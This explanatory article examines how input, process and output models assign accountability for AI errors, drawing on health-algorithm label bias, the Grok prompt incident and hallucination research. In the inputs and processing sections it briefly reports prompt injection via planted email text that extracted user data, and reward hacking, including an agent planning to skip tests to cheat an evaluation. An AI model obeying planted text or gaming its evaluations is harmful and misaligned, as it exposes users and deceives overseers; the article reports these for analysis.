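# Input, process and output models of accountability for AI systems, and the role of human review

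## The three-stage model and what it says about accountability

The input, process and output model describes a system by what goes in, what the system does with it, and what comes out. Introductory books on programming and systems analysis present it as the most basic description of a program. A thermostat, for example, takes in the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. Analysts describe factories the same way, with raw materials as the input and finished goods as the output. In the 1970s IBM turned the model into a documentation technique in which programmers break a large program into modules and record each module's inputs, processing and outputs.

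Writers on artificial intelligence also use the three-stage model to identify where an error arose, who controlled that part of the system, and therefore who should answer for the error. They usually add a human reviewer at the end to catch errors from the earlier stages.

Take an invented example. A benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. An AI system reads the records on each claim, computes a score and recommends that the office pay or refuse. A caseworker reviews each recommendation, seeing only the same records, and then pays or refuses. Every month 500 of the recommendations are wrong, for these reasons:

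| Where the fault lies | What went wrong | Wrong recommendations a month |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The records on the claim were wrong | 150 |
| Processing | The model gave a wrong answer from correct records | 250 |
| Use of the output | The office applied the score to claims outside its purpose | 100 |

No real office would start with this table. Someone would first have to work out the split, and it is far from clear that anyone could.

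Here, "output" means the system's recommendation, "decision" means the caseworker's payment or refusal, and "outcome" means what happens to the claimant afterwards, such as going a month without rent money. A fault is a defect at any stage, such as a wrong income figure. An error is a wrong recommendation or decision on a particular claim. One fault can produce hundreds of errors, but many faults produce none.

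### Where the system ends

The model doesn't specify where to draw the line between the system and its surroundings, and analysts tend to draw it where it suits their own purposes. The choice matters when something breaks. Suppose a room stays cold all winter because the installer put the thermostat above a radiator. An analyst who treats the thermostat as the system will find that it worked but received a misleading input from outside, while one who includes the whole building's heating and the installer will find that the system failed. They agree on the facts, but only the second analysis considers the installer.

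The supplier of the benefits model would naturally draw the system's boundary around its software. It would then have to explain 250 of the 500 errors, because the 150 wrong records come from outside the boundary and the 100 misapplied scores go wrong after the output has left it. A claimant would draw the boundary around the whole office and count all 500 errors, minus any the caseworkers corrected. The boundary can also include or exclude the caseworker. If the caseworker is inside it, the review is part of the processing, the output is the payment, and a wrong payment is a failure of the system. If the caseworker is outside it, they are a user of the output, and the same wrong payment looks like a personal lapse.

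Unlike calculators, AI systems go through the three stages twice. When developers build the system, training data is the input, training is the process, and a model is the output. When the office runs the system, records are the input, the model processes them, and a recommendation is the output. Because the output of the first round does the processing in the second, a bad set of training examples is an input fault for the developer and later a processing fault for the office that bought the model.

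### How the model came to AI

Official definitions and frameworks for AI now use the three stages. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. As revised in 2023, it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The OECD (2022) also published a framework for classifying AI systems along five dimensions. Three are data and input, the AI model, and task and output; the other two, economic context and "people and planet", cover the system's surroundings. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses nearly the same division in its guidance on managing AI risk and links groups of people to each part.

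*Looking Inside the Magical Black Box* (Aich and Burch, 2023) goes beyond this kind of classification to show where things go wrong. It appeared in the journal of ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology. The paper takes three kinds of bias from a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum and gives each a place in the model. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it discriminates against some people systematically and unfairly, so a system that makes random errors is faulty but not biased.

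Preexisting bias comes from society and usually enters with the input, for instance when developers train a system on records of past discrimination. Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware, software or programming, and Aich and Burch place it in processing. Emergent bias appears in use, when people misread an output or use the software for a purpose its makers never intended, or when values change and the software does not. Aich and Burch place it mostly at the point where someone turns an output into a decision. The three sources of error in the benefits office follow the same pattern, although most of those errors need not be biases.

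The paper's examples do not fit neatly into the stages where it places each type of bias. Its example of emergent bias is COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. But the paper attributes the problem with COMPAS to algorithms that learned mainly from historical crime statistics, which by its own definition is preexisting bias and belongs at the input. Its example of technical bias is an Amazon recruitment tool that excluded women's résumés. The paper reports that Amazon gave up the tool because the company could not identify the logic behind the discriminatory results. That gives little basis for assigning the bias to processing or to any other stage.

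More useful, probably, is what Aich and Burch did to the length of the model. Their procedure for managers has five steps:

- At the inputs, managers find out which variables the system uses, and run correlation studies to see whether an innocent-looking one (a measure of personal finances, say) stands in for age, ethnicity or gender.
- At the processes, they learn as much as they can about how the algorithm works, compare several models, and look harder at the inputs when a model nobody can explain does much better than one that people can.
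- At the outputs, they check whether results vary with those same traits and report the finding to whoever will decide.
- At the decisions, they ask whether acting on the output would discriminate against anyone.
- At the outcomes, they measure what actually happened, which in Aich and Burch's view too few enterprises do.

The first three of the five steps are the old model, and the last two come after the point where that model ends. Aich and Burch describe the decision as the moment when the system rejoins the outside world. They caution that involving a human does not rule out emergent bias, since humans have biases of their own. Their article is guidance for practitioners and reports no trial of the five steps, so it is evidence of how people use the model in AI, but not of how well the model works.

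### What accountability is

People often use "accountable" as little more than a compliment. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the word used this way to a dustbin full of good intentions, and proposed a narrower definition. He was writing about the European Union, but the definition also works well in other settings. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

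When Bovens wrote, scholars disagreed about the last element, and some thought that reporting and debate were enough. He sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it an actor is only volunteering information. He chose the softer word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people.

This definition excludes transparency and control, which are often mistaken for accountability. The benefits office could log and publish every record, score and keystroke, but it would not have accounted to anyone until a particular body could question it about a refusal. Control also includes orders, budgets and rules that steer conduct in advance. Accountability concerns past conduct, although officials who expect questions later may well behave differently now.

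By this standard, much AI policy concerns preparations for accountability. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* asks organisations to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. It describes accountability as the expectation that organisations will make their systems function properly and demonstrate that they have done so, but it doesn't specify who checks. *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, separates the roles more explicitly. Information and evaluation come first, and liability law, regulators and, to some extent, markets then use them to assign responsibility and set consequences. Tracing an error to the input, process or output stage is part of the information and evaluation step.

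The word "responsible" causes even more confusion. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four meanings. An actor is causally responsible for an event if the actor was a cause of it. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Liability means exposure to legal sanction, whether punishment or compensation. Moral responsibility concerns whether the event was the actor's own voluntary doing and whether the actor deserves blame for it.

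Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory for causal responsibility, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the event. In one of the 150 claims with wrong records, someone mistyped an income, the model gave weight to income, the office set a cut-off, and the caseworker approved the refusal. Together these conditions were enough to produce a wrongful refusal, and the rest would not have been enough if any one had been missing. So the typist, the developers, the managers and the caseworker are all causes. Porter and colleagues decline to rank them, because the test only establishes whether something was *a* cause.

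Causal responsibility is easy to establish on this test. In this scheme, it is necessary but not sufficient for liability and moral responsibility. Liability in negligence also requires a legal duty of care, a breach of that duty that caused the harm, and a harm within the duty's scope. Moral responsibility also requires control and knowledge, meaning that the actor could have done otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Accountability in Bovens's sense is different, because an ombudsman can make the office explain a refusal before anyone has established what caused it. The office may then give a good explanation and owe nothing.

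Porter and colleagues apply the distinctions to a fictitious collision at sea. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship when the connection drops. The ship switches to autonomous operation, but salt covers its camera lenses because of poor maintenance, and the system that classifies obstacles cannot identify the vessel ahead in time. The ships collide and several seafarers die. In the three-stage model, the input was bad, the processing could not compensate for it, and the system did not produce the output that should have changed the ship's course. The shore operator's failure to send a command was one of the causes, but it was outside the operator's control. Porter and colleagues therefore conclude that it is not morally attributable to the operator, though a failure to radio a warning to the other crew might be.

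They say that tracing the classifier's failure back to a person or a company could be extremely complicated, so a claimant may prefer to sue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, where the case is much easier to prove. If that is right, legal blame depends partly on which stage leaves the best evidence, which may not be the stage that contributed most.

The account has to come from people and institutions, because the AI system has no legal personality and, Porter and colleagues argue, is not a moral agent either, since it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. They mark its "decisions" with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones. Usually many people and institutions are involved, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He lists four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, start with whoever is at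 the top, treat any member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by what that person did. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate for blame and punishment.

Only that last strategy requires the forum to know who did what. A tribunal can order the benefits office to repay a claimant without knowing whether the error came from the records or the model. The case for tracing errors to stages is therefore strongest when different organisations are responsible for different stages, or when somebody wants to blame an individual or fix the fault.

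### Three propositions

The accountability claim that people rest on the three-stage model comes down to this:

1. Every error has a stage of origin.
2. Every stage has a party that controls it.
3. A person at the end can catch what the stages let through.

*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) contains a recent and very confident version of the first two. It states that accountability ensures that every AI decision, model modification and system action is traceable and attributable to defined human roles. The methods include documentation, checkpoints and a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Such a chart assigns duties in advance, but it cannot guarantee that an investigator will be able to match a particular error to one of those duties.

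The mistyped income already poses a difficulty for the first proposition, because the error had causes at several stages. Identifying a single stage of origin requires a rule for choosing among causes, and the natural rule is to pick the first stage that fell below the standard it should have met. This rule works well for a typing mistake but less well for the model's 250 errors a month. Those errors amount to 2.5 percent of claims, so if the supplier promised an error rate of 3 percent, the model performs as promised and there is arguably no fault.

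Official guidance places many parties at each stage. NIST's *Appendix A*, which describes the roles in an AI system's life cycle, assigns deployment to the task and output stage and lists system integrators, software developers, end users, operators, evaluators and domain experts among those who carry it out. Knowledge is also divided among the parties. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), on AI systems that carry out research, notes that a model provider may know of a limitation the user cannot see, while a user may ignore a clear warning. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the result "accountability fragmentation" and argues that it makes no doctrinal sense to hold one member of the chain responsible for the whole. It proposes keeping the regulated user as the primary responsible party and giving the others a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control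 and capacity to prevent harm. This proposal still divides responsibility, but it no longer assumes that a single party controls each stage.

The third proposition does not depend on the other two, since a caseworker can spot a wrong refusal without knowing where the error came from. In practice, accountability may have to rest on the third proposition alone when nobody can identify the stage where the error arose or the party that controlled it, because the reviewer's name is still on the file. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that if the person who signs off on an automated process does so in name only, people may believe that somebody is accountable when nobody has really checked the work. Even a diligent caseworker in the benefits office may be poorly placed to catch errors, because for 150 of the 500 errors the records on the desk support the wrong answer.

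## Inputs: data, instructions and context

The 150 wrong records in the benefits office are the easiest input faults to picture, because each is a mistake about one person that someone could look up and correct. Other input faults enter the system months before the first claim arrives. Some come from instructions, or from a stranger's text on a web page.

An AI system receives input at training time, when developers build the model, and at run time, when the model handles a particular case. A fault in the training data can affect every case that resembles the faulty examples until somebody retrains the model. At run time, a wrong record usually affects one claimant, but a wrong instruction can affect everyone at once.

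### Who controls the input

EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. In the benefits example, the software supplier is the provider and the office is the deployer. Together they still control only part of the input:

| When it enters | Input | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Examples | Data suppliers, and the institutions whose past conduct the data records |
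| Building | Labels, meaning the "right answer" attached to each example | The annotators who apply them, and the provider, which decides what counts as a right answer |
| Building | Feedback on the model's trial answers | Annotators and users |
| Running | System prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies every request | Usually the provider, sometimes the deployer |
| Running | Records on the case | The deployer, and whoever filled in the form |
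| Running | The request itself | The user |
| Running | Web pages, emails and documents that the system looks up | Often outsiders |

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) instead class training data and system prompts as "system factors", because these stay the same from one use to the next, and the user's request and any retrieved information as "contextual factors". This distinction roughly separates what the provider can fix from what it can't. They admit that it is unclear in places, and advise analysts to use whichever category helps them find a remedy.

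### Common faults in data and instructions

The effects of unrepresentative training data are hard to see in an average error rate. Suppose self-employed people make 500 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims but hardly appear in the training examples. The model might get 60 of their claims wrong, and 190 of the other 9,500. The total would be the same 250 model errors as before, which would still meet a promised error rate of 3 percent. But the error rate would be 12 percent for the self-employed and 2 percent for everyone else. To notice the difference, somebody would have to count the errors in self-employed people's claims separately.

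Wrong labels are harder still to notice, because developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same data. If caseworkers wrongly refused claims from people with irregular hours, and the developers treated those refusals as correct, the model will learn to refuse such claims. It will then score well in the test, where the same kind of wrong refusal counts as correct.

User feedback can similarly mislead a model, since people may reward a wrong answer because it agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, though a user would have seen a friendly and encouraging answer. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including one meant to make better use of user feedback.

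Out-of-date input produces answers that used to be right. If a claimant lost her job three weeks ago but the record still shows her salary, the system correctly calculates that someone with that salary doesn't qualify. Language models have the same problem with their training data, which stops at a cutoff date. In September 2024 Anthropic added a line to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt, telling the model not to describe reported events after the cutoff as unverified or as rumours, and just to tell the user its cutoff date. Ezell and colleagues suggest that users may otherwise have been misled, since they could not tell why the model seemed unaware of the news.

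When input is missing altogether, the output may just get vaguer. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support system that looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. Sometimes the lookup fails because the database limits the number of requests, and the system gives generic advice instead. The customer cannot tell that a better answer was available.

When instructions are unclear, an AI system may competently answer a slightly different question from the one intended. Asking for a three-sentence summary is clearer than asking for a "concise" one, which leaves the length open. If a caseworker asks for the "main" reasons to refuse a claim, the system may leave out one that the claimant could easily have disproved, and the summary will not show that anything is missing.

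### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Developers often want to predict something that nobody records, such as medical need or criminal behaviour, so they train the model on a recorded substitute, such as medical spending or arrests. If the substitute differs systematically from what they want to predict, the result is label bias.

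The best-known case comes from American health care in the 2010s. Health systems ran care-management programmes, which gave patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places were expensive, so they used commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) gained access, rare for outside researchers, to the inputs, scores and training objective of a widely used commercial algorithm, along with data on what happened to the patients.

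The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm took each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and produced a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. They compared the scores with the patients' health in the year the scores were meant to predict.

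Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer ranking, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

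The cause was the label, because the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending. Sicker people cost more on average, but only if they get treated, and Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust and discrimination within medicine. Because of the spending gap, even a perfect prediction of spending would have understated how ill Black patients were.

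The scores looked right because the usual check compared them with spending. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was therefore well calibrated for cost, meaning that patients with the same score cost about the same whatever their race. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it evaluated ten widely used ones, including this one. The choice had some justification, since the programmes existed partly to save money.

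To test the explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and changed only the label. They then looked at who made up the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores:

| What the model learned to predict | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs that the top group generated |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
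| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

This is strong evidence for an input fault, because the Black share nearly doubled even though the learning method stayed the same. It also shows that the health label had a disadvantage, at least for a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index of health and cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were planning to build the improvement into a later version.

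### What later studies added

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released synthetic ones that resemble them statistically. Researchers have repeatedly used these data, and their findings describe the synthetic patients rather than the real ones.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding correct information can make predictions worse. It compares two models trained to predict patients' future spending. The larger used 150 variables, including past spending and demographics, while the smaller used only the 128 about current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

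Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to acquire the record, and so is probably less likely to offend again. But the police are more likely to arrest that person again. A model that predicts arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise the person's score, whereas a model that predicts crime should use it to lower the score.

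In general, suppose a model uses variables X and Z to predict a true outcome Y, but is trained on a recorded stand-in, Y′. The model will predict Y better without Z if, among people with the same X, Z tends to rise with Y′ but falls with Y or has no relation to it. The proof measures error as the average squared difference and assumes that the prediction depends linearly on Z. To check the condition, developers need to know how Z relates to Y, but they are using Y′ because they have no data on Y. They therefore have to rely on a theory of how the records came about.

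Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, asked whether checking the commercial score against health itself would have exposed the problem. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, although nobody used it that way at the time. The average prediction was close to the observed one, at 1.35 conditions compared with 1.36. They then grouped patients by the characteristics that best predict illness. The score was too low by 0.78 conditions per patient in the sickest group, about a third of the data, and too high by between 0.19 and 0.72 in the four healthier groups, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

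The sickest group contained 49 percent of the Black patients' records and 33 percent of the White patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because Black patients were more often in the group for which the score performed badly. Another part arose within that group, where the score understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. A model trained on a health label showed no detectable error in any group.

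Finding a better label doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compares candidate labels on a small sample, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased label in this case. The hospital must still have recorded the better label for some patients.

### An instruction from inside the company

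On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and received an account of the debate over the claim, together with a South African protest song.

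xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. According to the statement, which VentureBeat quotes in full, the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or exactly what the new text was. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for an incident that February.

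If xAI's account is correct, this fault was unusually easy to trace, because within about two days the company could identify the input, the time of the change and the review that should have stopped it. There was still little accountability in Bovens's sense. Reporters asked questions for more than a day before xAI replied, and they had no power to make it name anyone.

A bad instruction is harder to notice the more closely its effects fit the question. Users noticed this one because the replies were plainly off topic. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, every answer would have been on topic, and only readers who knew the subject well might have suspected anything.

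### Text planted by outsiders

A system that reads web pages or emails also takes input from whoever wrote them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a page or email, and the system treats that text as an instruction. The attack is possible because the software around a language model typically combines the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any retrieved material into one text. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority over the rest, and can filter incoming text, but filters miss some attacks.

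Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 test of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which security researchers placed malicious instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information about the user without the user's knowledge. Checking the answer on the screen would not have helped, because the harm came from what the system sent elsewhere.

Prompt injection fits poorly with the idea that one party controls each stage. The attacker wrote the text, but the provider decided how the system would separate instructions from other material, and the deployer may have decided which mailboxes the system could read. The attacker is probably the most blameworthy and the least likely to appear when a forum asks for an explanation.

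Public incident reports are not enough to determine how often retrieved material causes wrong answers. Ezell and colleagues note that reporting to current AI incident databases is voluntary, and that reports usually omit sensitive material such as the system's reasoning and browsing history. Without a record of what the system retrieved, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an error came from a misleading web page or from the model misinterpreting an accurate one.

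### Wrong records and plausible outputs

At the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors reviewed the scores of patients referred to them, along with evidence of illness from medical records and insurance claims. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have made it 26.9 percent.

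The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate their effect, because the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). But eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled, so the figures do not isolate the doctors' judgement.

The caseworker in the benefits office has less information to work with. Suppose the income limit is 2,000 a month and someone has typed a claimant's income as 3,100 instead of 1,300. The system recommends refusal, which is the right answer for a person earning 3,100. A careful caseworker who applies the rule by hand to the income on file will reach the same answer, and may be more confident in it after checking. To catch the error, the caseworker would need to see a payslip or phone the claimant.

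## Processing: how the model is built and run

In the benefits office, 250 claims a month have correct records but still get a wrong recommendation. How much anyone can find out about what went wrong in processing depends mostly on whether the system is a set of written rules, a trained classifier or a language model.

### What an investigator can inspect

Suppose the office used a points score that its own staff wrote, and the system recommended refusing any claim with three or more points. This is how the score would treat the claimant whose monthly income someone typed as 3,100 instead of 1,300:

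| Rule | Points | This claim |
|---|---|---|
| Income above 2,000 a month | +4 | +4 |
| Savings above 10,000 | +3 | 0 |
| Partner in full-time work | +2 | 0 |
| Dependent child | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 3 (refuse) |

Anyone can see that the income line produced the refusal. With the correct income, the total would be −1 and the system would recommend payment. A rule can still be bad, but people can read it. If the claimant objects that four points is too many, the office can find out who chose the number and ask why.

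Developers might train a classifier on 50,000 past claims and the caseworkers' decisions on them. The training program would adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions matched those decisions as closely as possible. The finished model may have thousands of weights, many of which affect every claim. An investigator with access to the model can log each multiplication and reproduce a refusal exactly, but nobody chose the weights, and no single weight represents a rule such as "income above 2,000". If the investigator lowers the income and the score falls, then income mattered on that claim. This test doesn't show why the model treats income as it does, or whether it would do the same for a claimant with different savings.

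Aich and Burch call the two kinds of system symbolic and statistical, and give credit scores as an example of the symbolic kind. Lenders may well have derived the weights in a credit score from past repayments, so the example suggests that having a short list of fixed weights matters more for tracing a decision than whether a person wrote them. Aich and Burch add that a slight change to the training data can produce a different model. An investigator who retrains a classifier to study a fault may therefore end up studying a different classifier.

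A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, based on the combined text of the instructions, request and retrieved documents. The surrounding software picks one, often partly by chance, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. Large models have billions of weights, and a customer who rents one over the internet usually can't see them. Some models write out their reasoning before answering. An investigator can read this reasoning, but it may not reflect the calculation behind the answer.

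### Common processing faults

Training needs a measure of success, and the measure may reward something the developers don't want. The flaw in the health algorithm that predicted spending could count as a processing fault, because the manufacturer chose the training target.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a model can score well without doing the task, training may teach it to do that, which researchers call reward hacking. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests on its code. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. The model then misbehaved far outside those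 tasks, but an automated audit and many standard tests rated it about as well as before.

Later training can damage parts of a model's behaviour that worked. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which edits to a model lowered its scores on several benchmarks, and training on a specific task made a model forget things it had memorised. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured overconfidence in four related families of small open models before and after preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the answers people prefer. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by about 9 percentage points.

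Some faults are hard to reproduce because a model can give different outputs for the same input. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the DeepSeek-V3 model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. If the benefits system wrongly refuses a particular claim on one run in ten, an investigator who reruns the claim will probably see a correct recommendation, so the office needs to have kept the original output.

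The surrounding software can also fail while the model works as designed. Suppose the office's software passes only the first ten pages of each file to the model, and a claimant's payslip is on page eleven. The recommendation is wrong even though the record is correct and the model correctly handles what it receives. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a programming agent fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages. If one company supplies the model and another the software, each may be able to show that its own part passed its tests.

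### Why language models state falsehoods confidently

A language model summarising a claim may add an employment date that appears nowhere in the file. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace them first to pretraining, in which a model learns to match the patterns in an enormous body of text, and then to the tests that developers use afterwards.

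The argument about pretraining assumes that all the training text is true, to show that falsehoods would appear even then. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counted whatever the source documents contain as fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, so repeating one of Wikipedia's mistakes would not count. In practice, models also repeat errors from their training text.

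Kalai and colleagues start from a task that ought to be easier than writing, namely judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

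error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, which is often tiny compared with |E|. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off with their actual share of the training text. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fit the text better, and training would normally have found it.

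The proof treats the two sides of the cut-off separately. The model writes each false statement above the cut-off at least twice as often as that statement appears in the test. Below the cut-off, the model gives too little probability to true statements. If δ is small, the total probability below the cut-off is still about right, so most of the probability missing from those true statements must go to false ones.

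If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for preferring the right date over the 364 wrong ones. If it spreads its probability evenly, every date gets 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364. The model therefore rejects the true date along with the false ones and gets half the test wrong. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate when it writes a date is 364/365, just above that minimum.

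Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing in this way using a method from Alan Turing, which takes the share of observations that occur exactly once as an indication of how much remains unseen. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts δ, 2/364 and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For 100 million examples, that leaves about 18 percent before subtracting δ. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those appear often in the training text.

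Some errors arise because the model represents the material badly. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, but a model may receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out first and counted correctly.

Hallucination isn't inevitable, according to Kalai and colleagues. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would match the training text very poorly, and pretraining optimizes models for a close match.

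Developers try to remove these errors in post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests make this harder. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better however poor the odds. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a made-up fact.

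They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models with 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who wanted a high score would have left it out. When the instructions stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The scoring rule therefore affects which version looks better, but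 the experiment didn't involve training any models, so it doesn't show whether developers would build more reliable ones if the leaderboards changed.

### Replies to Kalai and colleagues

Some researchers think hallucination has a more fundamental cause than incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such limits guarantee some hallucination and that scoring makes it worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions are unanswerable, but says a model can decline to answer them.

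Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that training can't teach a language model to say "I don't know" for the right reasons. In their view, a transformer, the usual design for language models, only continues patterns in text and can't detect that it lacks a fact. It produces "I don't know" as one more pattern, when the wording of a request calls for it. They propose an outside program that checks each claim against a structured body of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments. This is good evidence for outside checking where such a body of facts exists, but it can't show that training would never work.

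Moon's experiment gives some support to both sides. Adding one line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent, so small models can abstain. But with that line, raising the stated threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have increased it. In a separate test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, and they barely responded to the threshold. This looks much like the wording effect that Ackermann and Emanuilov describe. However, the main experiment used models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the four frontier models in the 2026 study did abstain more as the threshold rose. Even so, at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

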